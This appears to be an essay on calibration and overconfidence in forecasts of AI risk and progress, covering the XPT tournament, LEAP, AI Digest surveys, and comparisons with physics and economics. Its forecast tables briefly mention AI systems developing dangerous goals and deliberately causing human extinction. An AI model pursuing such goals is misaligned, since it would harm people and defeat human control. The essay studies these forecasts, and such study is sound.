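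Coherent forecasters treat each other's changes of mind as evidence. When Dee changes her answer, Eli learns something, because he assumes that she has a good reason. But seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers didn't make that assumption about the researchers. They evidently didn't see the researchers as people who share their worldview but have more information.

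The forecasters also disagreed about what some evidence would mean. The organisers asked how likely it was that the world economy would grow by more than 15%, several times its normal rate, in at least one year before 2070. The worried group's median probability was 43% and the sceptics' was 2%, and the groups' ranges didn't overlap. Ten participants thought such growth would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Some would take it as proof that people could control very powerful AI, and others as proof that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous. Both groups were split this way, so even people who gave similar probabilities of catastrophe had different ideas of how it would happen.

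These answers about hypothetical evidence are shaky. The worried participants considered one scenario twice, in which AI causes two separate disasters, the second deadlier than the first. Their median probability of existential catastrophe in that scenario was 37% when they spent about ten minutes on it, and 17% when they spent about an hour on a fuller version. They also said that new AI policies would hardly change their estimates, although several of them had just lowered their estimates because of such policies. So the 5% figure is only a rough guide to how much the two sides will converge by 2030.

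### Different starting points

Much of the remaining disagreement was about the longer term. The two groups gave fairly similar probabilities for a serious AI disaster within the next thousand years, but they expected it at different times.

| Period | Sceptics' median | Worried participants' median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |

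The two groups' largest disagreement about the years before 2100 was over what goals AI systems would have. The worried group's median probability that AI would deliberately cause human extinction was 12%, and the sceptics' was 0.02%. They were much closer on whether people would use AI to cause extinction, at 0.5% and 0.03%. The sceptics accepted that an AI system could develop dangerous goals, but saw no compelling reason to think such goals more likely than harmless ones. They also expected slower adoption. Their median probability that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely used was 20%, compared with 4% in the worried group.

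These answers reflected a disagreement about the burden of proof. Both sides accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that a species which has survived for hundreds of thousands of years will die out within decades. The worried participants thought it was the claim that humans will survive alongside something more intelligent than they are, since so many large animals died out after humans arrived.

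A forecast can depend almost entirely on which outcome the forecaster treats as the default. If a catastrophe requires five independent things to go wrong, each with a 50% chance, its probability is about 3%, but if survival requires five independent things to go right at the same odds, the probability of catastrophe is about 97%. One worried participant described the two camps similarly, as treating either success or failure as the default.

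Rosenberg and colleagues think the groups began with different priors and then got little new evidence from talking to each other. They say they don't know why the two sides reason so differently, but suggest a mix of knowledge about AI, professional training, personality, social incentives and other factors. Differences in knowledge would fit the idea that the groups hold different information, but training, personality and incentives are not evidence about AI. If those three explain much of the gap, Cowen and Hanson's complaint has some merit, because neither side has shown that its training or temperament is the better guide.

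### Can everyone be calibrated after all?

Private information could explain most of the gap between the XPT's groups before they talked, and it can explain the gap between almost any extreme pair on a large panel. It explains much less of the gap that remained after the 2023 collaboration. For both groups to have been calibrated, at least one must have had important knowledge that it couldn't put into words in two months, and the other must have been right to ignore the resulting forecasts. Some knowledge may well be that hard to express, but the participants' own explanations point more to different starting beliefs than to different facts.

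Employees of AI companies more plausibly have private information, especially about dates. An unreleased model's capabilities are strong evidence about the next year or two but rather weak evidence about whether humanity will survive until 2100. But the employees' forecasts are public, so outsiders can take them into account without seeing the model. An outsider who ignores those forecasts must think that the employees are biased or reason badly, which is a different explanation of the disagreement from private information.

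Even when calibrated forecasters have different evidence, the variance between their predicted dates can't on average exceed the variance they state. If a panel's date intervals are repeatedly too narrow for how much its members disagree, at least some of them are overconfident, whatever they privately know.

If starting beliefs differ, two people can both be reasonable without both being calibrated. Suppose a thousand civilisations are in the same position as ours, and each has a sceptic who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.12% and a worried expert who puts it at 20%. No number of catastrophes would make both groups calibrated. If catastrophe happens in 200 of the civilisations, the worried experts are calibrated and the sceptics are far too confident. If it happens in one, the sceptics are about right. If it happens in 50, neither group is calibrated, and only the sceptics are overconfident,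 in the sense of being too close to zero.

There is only one civilisation to observe, so calibration has to be judged over a larger set of past cases. A sceptic might choose past predictions that a new technology would bring disaster, most of which were wrong. A worried expert might choose encounters between a species and a more capable one, many of which ended badly for the less capable species. Each could be well calibrated on their own set and badly calibrated on the other's.

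## What do the forecasts that can already be checked show?

Sceptics and worried experts have less room to argue about their own forecasts, once the outcomes are known, than about which past cases resemble AI risk. By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts on those questions in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

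### The tournament's first results

The 38 questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. On four questions about AI test results, the Forecasting Research Institute compared the groups by the probability each had assigned to the actual results.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
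| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI progress surprised both groups, but it surprised the superforecasters more. If the four results were independent, the experts gave the combination about 65 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. But all four depended on how fast language models improved, so together they may provide little more evidence than a single result. The olympiad result alone favours the experts by less than 4 to 1. The fair figure is somewhere between these two, so the results are moderate evidence that the experts understood AI progress better in 2022.

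Both groups overestimated progress on climate technology, whereas they had underestimated it on AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts had expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

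Across all 38 questions, the tournament's groups were about equally accurate. The best and worst were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which is not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. So these results don't exempt superforecasters from doubts that apply to the experts.

Individuals in both groups failed to beat two very simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about things that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation. It may have done slightly better than the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

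The success of simple rules gives some support to sceptics who expect the world to go on much as before. But the same expectation led them to forecast AI test results poorly, and we can't tell from the 38 questions whether extinction is more like the questions where simple rules worked or the ones about AI tests.

All these scores measure accuracy, not calibration. Counting how often people's intervals contained the outcome would be a more direct check for overconfidence.

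### Were the more accurate forecasters more worried?

The institute also compared each participant's short-run accuracy with their estimates of long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

The most important result for the dispute about extinction is that the accurate forecasters didn't cluster at either end of the range of extinction forecasts. If they had, that would have been an indirect reason to trust the forecasts at that end. As it is, the short-run record doesn't show whether the sceptics or the worried experts are overconfident, nor does it show that both are equally close to the truth.

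The tournament would probably have revealed a strong link between skill and worry, but it could easily have missed a modest one. With all 169 participants, a study of this kind has about an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.21, and a smaller chance if some people skipped questions. A score on 38 questions is also a noisy measure of skill. If the score has a correlation of 0.6 with a person's real skill, a real correlation of 0.35 between skill and worry would appear as only 0.21.

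Expecting fast progress is different from expecting extinction, so the experts' better results on the AI questions don't on their own vindicate the worried side. In the institute's 2023 project, sceptics and worried experts gave nearly the same probability that AI would surpass people at most economically relevant thinking by 2100. A sceptic surprised by the olympiad result should expect powerful AI sooner, and so should probably raise their extinction estimate for 2050. Their estimate for 2100 may hardly change if they already thought powerful AI likely by then and expected people to survive it.

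Another set of questions resolves in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

### Forecasts for 2025

The AI Digest, a publication that explains AI developments, surveyed a much more worried group. It asked 421 people to forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

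| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
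| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasts of test scores were good, though some were too high and others too low. Forecasting was also somewhat easier than the table suggests, because the organisers updated the starting scores a few weeks after the survey opened. By then, OpenAI's o3 model had raised the FrontierMath score to 24% and the SWE-Bench score to 71.7%.

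The forecasters did worse on AI's effects outside the laboratory. They greatly underestimated revenue and greatly overestimated public concern. Part of the revenue error came from an out-of-date starting figure, which should have been about $6.4 billion. But many respondents also underestimated growth, expecting revenue to double or triple in a year when it grew about 4.8-fold.

Forecasters in the survey also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the dangers its models pose. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The Brier score of these forecasts is 0.26, about the same as for answering 50% each time, but three questions are far too few to judge anyone by.

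People who expected the most powerful AI by 2030 predicted higher AI test scores than people who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Even if one group had been clearly more accurate, that wouldn't have settled when such AI will arrive. Ege Erdil, for example, whose dates for powerful AI are among the later ones, may expect test scores to rise quickly and still doubt that they measure progress towards AI that can replace workers.

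### Mathematics, long tasks and forecasting itself

LEAP's forecasts have had less time to be tested, but AI has already exceeded some of them. In August and September 2025, the panel estimated how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. These are seven famous mathematical problems for which a foundation offered prizes in 2000, and people had since solved only one. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the experts' median estimate was 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

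AI produced solutions to two of them within fifteen months. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which computers can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checkers the next day.

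A single surprise of this size is weak evidence. Some panellists may also have given low answers because of the prize rules rather than doubts about AI's mathematical ability. The rules require at least two years between publication and an award, and many panellists argued that this made the 2027 and 2030 dates almost impossible. They could be right about the award even if they underestimated AI.

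The most optimistic quarter of the experts had given at least a 50% chance by 2030. Panellists with high forecasts often cited the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company and its collaborators were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. Others dismissed such corporate statements. LEAP quotes one expert who relied on the head of the prize foundation, who thought AI was still very far from contributing. OpenAI released its solution about twenty months after the DeepMind remark. Here an insider's public forecast was useful evidence that many outsiders ignored, but one success doesn't show how reliable company leaders generally are.

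Forecasts of when the Riemann hypothesis would be proved were also too late. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who noted that a week before the proof appeared, forecasters still expected it around 2035.

Another LEAP question was about METR's "time horizon". METR measures how long software tasks take human experts, then finds the length at which an AI model succeeds 80% of the time. When the panel's survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3.

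On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. In less than three weeks, the longest horizon had grown by most of what the panel expected for the whole year. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when the horizon would reach eight hours, and the median forecast was 2030 among experts and 2028 among superforecasters. If the horizon kept doubling every four months, the rate Kokotajlo estimated in April, it would pass eight hours before the end of 2026.

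Forecasters have also had to revise their opinion of AI's forecasting ability. In July 2026 the institute announced that AI systems had probably matched skilled human forecasters on its own test, ForecastBench. De Neufville had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions, but in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) he thinks they are close. He also works with a company that builds such systems.

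### A test for questions without an answer

Most questions about AI risk won't resolve for years, but forecasters change their answers in the meantime. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021), the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin showed how to use those changes to test whether people respond sensibly to news.

The test measures uncertainty by the forecaster's stated variance, p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. Suppose news moves the forecaster from p to a new probability q. The fall in uncertainty is

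p(1 − p) − q(1 − q) = (p − q) + (q² − p²)

A consistent forecaster's possible values of q average to p, so the first bracket averages zero. For the same reason, the average of q² − p² equals the average of (q − p)², the squared revision. The expected squared revision therefore equals the expected fall in uncertainty. The expected sum of all squared revisions until the answer is known is the forecaster's initial uncertainty, p(1 − p).

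For example, a forecaster starts at 20%, which gives an uncertainty of 0.16. A report next year will move them to either 0% or 40%, with equal probability. If they move to 40%, they stay there until the outcome is known.

| Path | Chance | Sum of squared revisions |
|---|---|---|
| 20% → 0% | 50% | 0.04 |
| 20% → 40% → 0% | 30% | 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20 |
| 20% → 40% → 100% | 20% | 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.40 |

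Weighted by their chances, the three sums average 0.16, as they should.

A forecaster whose squared revisions repeatedly add up to more than their starting uncertainty is overreacting to news or started out too sure. For example, a forecaster who moves from 20% to 60% and back twice accumulates 0.64, four times their starting uncertainty of 0.16, and is no closer to an answer. Totals that are repeatedly too low suggest that the forecaster is ignoring news.

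The test is especially strict for people who give tiny probabilities. A sceptic who says 0.12% has a starting uncertainty of only 0.0012, and a single revision to 3.6% would use all of it. A worried expert at 20% would have to move to 60% to do the same. If many sceptics later moved to 5%, that would be good evidence that they had been overconfident. Few have moved that far, which could mean that their confidence was justified or that they are stubborn.

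### How forecasters have revised their dates

The test also works for forecasts of dates if it uses the variance of the forecaster's distribution. The expected sum of squared changes in the mean date equals the expected fall in variance. The AI Futures Project relies on the same principle when it tells a reader that its uncertainty should shrink on average as data arrive. Uncertainty can still grow in a given year, especially if powerful AI starts to look further away and the probability spreads over more years.

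The project's members have moved their forecasts both later and earlier. Eli Lifland's median date for AGI went from 2031 in April 2025 to 2033 in July and 2035 in November. In early 2026 he and Kokotajlo both moved their dates for AI that could replace a company's programmers about a year and a half earlier. Kokotajlo had shortened his estimate of how quickly METR's time horizon doubles, from 5.5 months to 4. He had also lowered the time horizon he thought such an AI would need, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* gives these reasons, only some of which are new measurements.

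*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly earlier dates in August. In November, after METR estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work, Lifland and colleagues all came to think a superhuman AI researcher was likely in 2027. Before that, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given a 50% chance of one before 2029.

Critics may see such changes as proof that the forecasters don't know what they are doing, but the changes up to August were small for people who claimed so little certainty. Lifland's two revisions in 2025 have squares that add up to 8. An interval as wide as the one Kokotajlo gave earlier in 2026, from 2027 to beyond 2050, implies a variance of at least 80 if it follows a bell curve. If Lifland was about as unsure, he had used up roughly a tenth of his variance. (These are medians of skewed distributions,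 so the comparison is rough.)

The test can't show that the November jump was excessive, even though it looks more dramatic. When a forecaster starts at 50%, the squared revision always equals the fall in uncertainty, whether the new figure is 55% or 99%, so any single move from 50% passes. Kokotajlo would begin to fail the test if he moved back and forth by large amounts.

LEAP covers more people but fewer revisions. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, asked 264 experts and superforecasters twice, about nine months apart, to rate how important AI will be by 2040 on Nate Silver's ten-level scale. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most people's answers changed by one level or less, but 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one.

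Those are large moves for nine months. The experts' combined distribution has a standard deviation of only a little over one level, and a typical expert's own distribution is narrower. Some people may have learned a lot, but others may have filled in the form differently the second time. Careless answers can change forecasts even when there is no news, which can make a panel appear to overreact.

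Forecasts in surveys of AI researchers have also moved earlier. The median forecast for human-level machine intelligence was 2061 in a 2018 paper and 2047 in the 2023 survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis (2026)* leaves open whether researchers were responding to real progress or continuing an old habit of placing AGI some 15 to 25 years away.

Repeatedly predicting that AGI is 20 years away isn't irrational in itself. A person who thinks AGI has a 3.4% chance of arriving each year will always put the median 20 years ahead, until it arrives. But under that forecast, the chance of waiting 60 years is only one in eight, so the position gets harder to defend as decades pass.

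None of these series can settle who is overconfident. In the worked example, a perfectly calibrated forecaster's total was 0.04 half the time and 0.40 a fifth of the time, so one history is very little evidence of whether someone is overconfident. The AI Futures forecasters also changed milestones, and they all respond to the same METR measurements. A convincing test would follow many people on many largely unrelated questions, with the same wording each time.

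### Shared errors and narrow intervals

A group's forecasts can miss because its members' intervals are too narrow or because their estimates are all biased in the same direction. Forecasters should widen intervals that are too narrow, but if they share a bias they should shift their estimates, since widening the intervals alone would leave them centred in the wrong place.

Resolved questions can show both that forecasters' intervals were too narrow and that forecasters shared an error, whereas disagreement can show only the first. On AI capabilities, resolved questions mostly point to a shared tendency to underestimate progress. Both groups in the XPT expected too little progress on all four tests, and LEAP's panel has since made the same mistake on mathematics and probably on METR's tasks. The AI Digest's respondents, who expected fast progress from the start, mostly avoided it on test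 scores.

The best sign that experts' intervals are narrow comes from LEAP's own distributions. Across all the questions that let experts express uncertainty, Murphy and colleagues found that each expert's own uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variation in forecasts and disagreement between experts for 51%.

The experts therefore disagree slightly more than a realistic panel could on average, even before counting the errors of their mean. If the mean typically misses by as much as the experts differ from it, their intervals should be about 44% wider. The shares depend on curves the researchers fitted to three points from each person, and many of the questions are about the same underlying progress. But the shares cover many more questions than the one about labour force participation, so they are better evidence that AI experts' intervals are too narrow.

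## In other fields, has disagreement between experts been a sign of overconfidence?

The LEAP experts disagree about AI by slightly more than their stated uncertainty allows, which suggests that their intervals are too narrow. But nobody knows most of the outcomes yet. Physicists and economists have published estimates with stated uncertainties for decades, and many of the right answers are now known. Their records show whether unusually wide disagreement has been a sign of overconfidence.

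### Physical constants

A physicist who measures a constant such as the speed of light publishes a value with an error bar, which normally extends one standard deviation either way. If physicists judge their errors correctly and the errors follow a bell curve, about 68% of the error bars should contain the true value, and 98% intervals should miss it only 2% of the time.

Henrion and Fischhoff's *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (2002, first published in 1986) found that physicists' 98% confidence intervals missed far more often than the expected 2% of the time. Among 306 estimates of particle properties, 7% of the intervals missed. For seven other quantities, with 14 to 40 estimates each, between 7% and 57% missed, with a median of 14%. Robert Millikan's 1912 measurement of the electron's charge was wrong by three standard deviations because he used a faulty figure for the viscosity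 of air.

Jeng reports in *A selected history of expectation bias in physics* that the results for all but one of the constants studied were more scattered than their error bars allowed. The exception was a check on the standard unit of electrical resistance, for which physicists knew the answer should be exactly one. Given their error bars, there was only a 1 in 200 chance that their results would be so close to one. The physicists had apparently nudged their measurements or calculations towards the expected answer.

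Agreement between physicists has misled people in other cases too. Published values for the speed of light would cluster around one figure for years and then jump to another, often many error bars away. Six measurements made before 1973 of a small asymmetry between matter and antimatter agreed reasonably well, but later, more accurate ones differ from the earlier average by about seven standard deviations.

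Jeng also describes a physicist who seems to have abandoned the right answer because it conflicted with other physicists' result. In 1915 Einstein and de Haas measured a magnetic property of the electron that they expected to equal 1, and got 1.02, give or take 0.10. The correct value is about 2. Samuel Barnett had independently found 2.0 and 2.3, but after hearing of their result he repeated his experiments and reported a value between 1.1 and 1.4.

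Newer experiments have this problem too. In *Not Normal*, Bailey (2016) collected 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities and compared each one with the others of the same quantity. The table shows how often two measurements differed by more than twice their combined standard error, and how often by more than five times.

| Measurements | More than 2 standard errors apart | More than 5 standard errors apart |
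|---|---|---|
| Expected with correct errors and a bell curve | 4.6% | 0.00006% |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% |
| Medical research | 18% | 2.0% |
| Physical constants | 22% | 7.8% |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 12% |

Bailey found the most disagreement in the comparisons between laboratories, in which several laboratories measured the same thing, such as the age of an archaeological sample, without knowing one another's results or what answer to expect. These comparisons also involved different kinds of measurement from the rest of the data, so the laboratories' not knowing what to expect may not be the reason they disagreed more. But Bailey also found that physics results published close together in time agreed better than results published far apart, as one would expect if recent work influenced physicists.

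Good calibration is possible, though. When six of the most experienced national laboratories compared physical standards such as length and mass, their differences came fairly close to a bell curve, but the differences between their chemical analyses did not.

### The Birge ratio

Physicists often measure excess disagreement with the Birge ratio. Its namesake, Raymond Birge, published a systematic study of the constants in 1929, which Physics Today's *Adjusting the values of the fundamental constants* treats as the start of the field. For n measurements,

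Birge ratio = √(χ² / (n − 1))

χ² (chi-squared) is calculated by dividing each measurement's distance from the average by its stated error, squaring the result and adding up the squares. The average gives more weight to measurements with smaller errors. If the errors are independent and the physicists have judged them correctly, χ² will be about n − 1, so the ratio will be about 1. A ratio well above 1 means that at least some of the stated errors are probably too small.

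Suppose three laboratories report 10, 12 and 14, each with a stated error of 1. The average is 12, so χ² is 4 + 0 + 4 = 8, and the ratio is √(8/2) = 2. The results are twice as scattered as the stated errors imply. Even if the errors were stated correctly, three measurements would give a ratio this high about 2% of the time.

The Particle Data Group's *Review of Particle Physics* (2024) uses this ratio to correct its published averages. If the ratio is 1 or less, the group leaves the error of the average unchanged. If the ratio is somewhat higher, the group multiplies the error by it, which in this example would raise the error from about 0.6 to 1.2. If the ratio is very high, the group may make an educated guess at the error or decline to publish an average. The group reasons that at least one laboratory has probably understated its error, and since nobody knows which, it assumes they all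 did so to the same degree.

This correction widens the error range without moving the average, so it doesn't help much if most of the laboratories have made the same mistake. The Particle Data Group warns that, fairly often, most of the results are wrong and the outliers are right. But it also says that most of its averages have changed little as measurements have become more precise.

In Bailey's figures for physical constants, differences of more than one standard error are about 1.3 times as common as the reported standard errors imply, but differences of more than five are over 100,000 times as common. Doubling every standard error would make the typical measurement look less reliable than it is, and very large differences would still be much more common than the doubled errors implied.

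### Why forecasters should disagree less than laboratories

A physical constant has the same value for everyone who measures it, and each laboratory makes many of its own mistakes. If two laboratories each correctly report an error of 1 unit, their results will therefore typically differ by about 1.4 units. Forecasters also share uncertainty about things that haven't happened yet, which doesn't make their forecasts differ.

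Suppose each member of a large panel forecasts the date of some AI milestone with a standard deviation of 10 years. Unforeseeable events, such as wars or lucky discoveries, contribute a standard deviation of 8 years, and gaps in the forecaster's own knowledge contribute 6. (Variances add, and 64 + 36 = 100.) If the panel is realistic, its members' central dates should on average have a standard deviation of at most 6 years, and its Birge ratio should be about 0.6 or less.

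A ratio of 1 would be fine for laboratories, but it would suggest that these forecasters were overconfident, at least if it persisted over many questions. LEAP's experts have a ratio just above 1 across their questions. A low ratio doesn't rule out overconfidence, because a panel's members may all have underestimated the uncertainty they share.

### How sure economists are

Economic forecasters face the same kind of shared uncertainty. The Survey of Professional Forecasters, now run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, has collected economists' forecasts since 1968. The economists estimate how likely growth, inflation and other measures are to fall within certain ranges, such as 2% to 3%.

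Campbell and Moore's *Overprecision in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2024) compared 16,559 forecasts from the survey with what happened. The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024) reports that the economists were 53% confident on average but right 23% of the time. Even when they were 100% confident, they were right only about two-thirds of the time.

The economists' mistake was to expect a hit rate much higher than 23%, which isn't bad in itself because the ranges can be narrow. The study found little optimistic bias, according to Psychology & Psychiatry Journal's *Study Results from University of California Berkeley Update Understanding of Psychology* (2024), so the economists weren't simply too optimistic about the economy. The forecasts cover far fewer than 16,559 separate outcomes, because many economists answered each question. But they span more than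 fifty years, so one unlucky shock can't explain the result.

The economists' calibration depended on how far ahead they were forecasting. Marco Del Negro, an economist at the New York Fed, studied the same survey's forecasts from 1982 to 2022, as Axios describes in *Forecasters get more overconfident the further into the future they look* (2024). He reports on the bank's blog, Liberty Street Economics (2024), that the forecasters' stated uncertainty roughly matched the size of their errors for forecasts up to a year ahead, but not for longer ones. This is another reason to doubt that a good short-range record carries over to forecasts about AI that look decades ahead.

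Company executives do even worse at forecasting the stock market. For *Managerial Miscalibration*, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey collected more than 13,300 forecasts from executives over ten years. The executives' 80% intervals contained the actual return only 36% of the time. If the errors followed a bell curve, the intervals would have had to be about 2.7 times as wide to contain it 80% of the time.

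### How overconfidence causes disagreement

Economists have also studied why forecasters make such errors. In *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior*, Broer and Kohlhas found that professional forecasters revise their forecasts too much, and suggested that forecasters trust their own information more than they should. Forecasters might also revise too much for strategic reasons. In *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts*, Adam, Kuang and Xie (2025) separated the effects of public news from the rest of each revision, and also attributed the errors to overconfidence.

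If this is right, it helps explain why disagreement and narrow intervals go together. Suppose a large group of economists all start out expecting growth of 2%, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. Each then does a private analysis with an independent error of 1 point. The table compares economists who know the size of this error with economists who think it is only half a point.

| | Economists who judge their analysis correctly | Economists who trust it too much |
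|---|---|---|
| Weight on their own analysis | 50% | 80% |
| Uncertainty they state | 0.71 points | 0.45 points |
| Disagreement between them | 0.50 points | 0.80 points |
| Their typical error | 0.71 points | 0.82 points |

When the economists trust the analysis too much, they disagree more and state less uncertainty. The ratio of disagreement to stated uncertainty rises from 0.7 to 1.8, even though both groups have the same information.

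Deaves, Lei and Schröder's *Forecaster Overconfidence and Market Survey Performance* reports that, among German stock market forecasters, the weaker ones gave more extreme forecasts and their intervals were less likely to contain the outcome. An extreme forecast on that panel was therefore some evidence that the forecaster was overconfident, though a forecaster can also look extreme because everyone else has missed something.

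### When everyone agreed and was wrong

In the autumn of 2000, none of the fifty well-known forecasters on the Blue Chip panel predicted the US recession that began the next year, according to the economist Dean Baker. That December, the economists in the Philadelphia Fed's survey expected, on average, that the economy would grow by 3.3% in 2001. Actual growth was 0.8%.

Economists have long argued about whether disagreement can measure uncertainty. Disagreement is a convenient measure because many surveys ask only for a single best guess. In 1987 Victor Zarnowitz and Louis Lambros distinguished agreement between people's best guesses from each person's own uncertainty.

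Kajal Lahiri and Xuguang Sheng split forecast errors into a part that everyone shares and a part specific to each forecaster in a 2010 paper. The result was a simple equation:

uncertainty = disagreement + variance of the shared shocks

*Economic Policy Uncertainty* (2023) cites this work as evidence that disagreement is a reliable stand-in for uncertainty, while *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) cites it for the conditions under which the two differ. The equation is compatible with both, because disagreement rises and falls with uncertainty when the shared part stays about the same, but uncertainty can rise sharply without a change in disagreement if the shared part grows.

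Disagreement can fall as uncertainty rises. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* describes one mechanism, the "stale-consensus effect". When forecasters' information gets old, they all fall back on the long-run average, so their forecasts move closer together even though each forecaster knows less about the present.

*Agreed and Disagreed Uncertainty* (2023) describes another mechanism and tests its effects using surveys of consumers. In its model, bigger shocks to the economy raise uncertainty and reduce disagreement, while less reliable information raises both. When uncertainty rose and disagreement fell, a large and lasting economic contraction typically followed, so the agreement was not a good reason for reassurance.

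### Bias, information and noise

People can also disagree because they know different things or make different random mistakes. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) presents a model to separate these causes and applies it to forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, the tournament team that produced the first superforecasters.

They explain the idea with two tosses of a fair coin. The forecasters estimate the chance that both land heads, and someone with no further information should say 25%. A biased forecaster who thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time says 36%. An informed forecaster who has seen the first toss says 50% if it was heads and 0% if it was tails. A noisy forecaster has seen an unrelated toss and mistaken it for the first one, so they also say 50% or 0%, but their answer has nothing to do with the outcome.

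The informed and noisy forecasters give the same two answers equally often, so we need the outcomes to tell which of them knows something. When the informed forecaster says 50%, both tosses land heads half the time. When the noisy forecaster gives a forecast, both tosses land heads a quarter of the time, whether the forecast is 50% or 0%. Noise has made this person overconfident, even though their forecasts are right on average.

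The real forecasts were about yes-or-no questions that stayed open for at most 180 days, and the main results use forecasts made 30 days before the answer was known. In the table, an information score of 1 would mean knowing the outcome. Noise uses the same scale but has no upper limit. Positive bias means overestimating the chance that things will change.

| | Bias | Information | Noise | Brier score |
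|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.36 | 0.32 | 1.02 | 0.19 |
| Superforecasters | −0.09 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.08 |

Superforecasters knew more than untrained people and had less bias, but about half of their advantage in accuracy came from having less noise in their forecasts. For ordinary forecasters, Satopää and colleagues estimate that removing all noise would cut the Brier score by roughly 50%. Removing bias or supplying all the missing information would each cut it by about 25%.

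These estimates also give a minimum for how much of the disagreement was noise, if people's random mistakes were independent. Information that two people share can't make them disagree, so each untrained person's information contributes at most 0.32 to the variance between them, compared with 1.02 from noise. Noise therefore made up at least 76% of their disagreement. Two superforecasters who each have 60% of all there is to know must share at least 20%, so each has at most 40% that the other lacks. This means noise made up at least 41% of their disagreement. The true shares could be lower if many people made the same mistakes, for instance by reading the same misleading article.

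*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues) found that simple averaging improves accuracy almost entirely by reducing noise. This fits the idea that much of the disagreement in these tournaments was random error.

In about the last ten days before a question closed, superforecasters became more biased than ordinary trained teams because they were too sure that nothing would change. Satopää and colleagues suspect that the competition encouraged this. A forecaster who thinks an event has a 5% chance but reports 0.5% gets a slightly better score 95% of the time, and may win the tournament if the unlikely events don't happen. Superforecasters who learned this habit might also give human extinction from AI a lower probability than they believe, but nobody has tested that.

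### How far this record applies to AI

The history of physics strengthens the case that the LEAP experts' intervals are too narrow. When physicists' results differed by more than their stated errors allowed, those errors usually turned out to be too small. The economic evidence is less direct, because Campbell and Moore compared forecasts with outcomes rather than with other forecasts. But it shows that professional forecasters can remain overconfident for decades, even with regular feedback. AI experts get much less feedback on their long-range forecasts.

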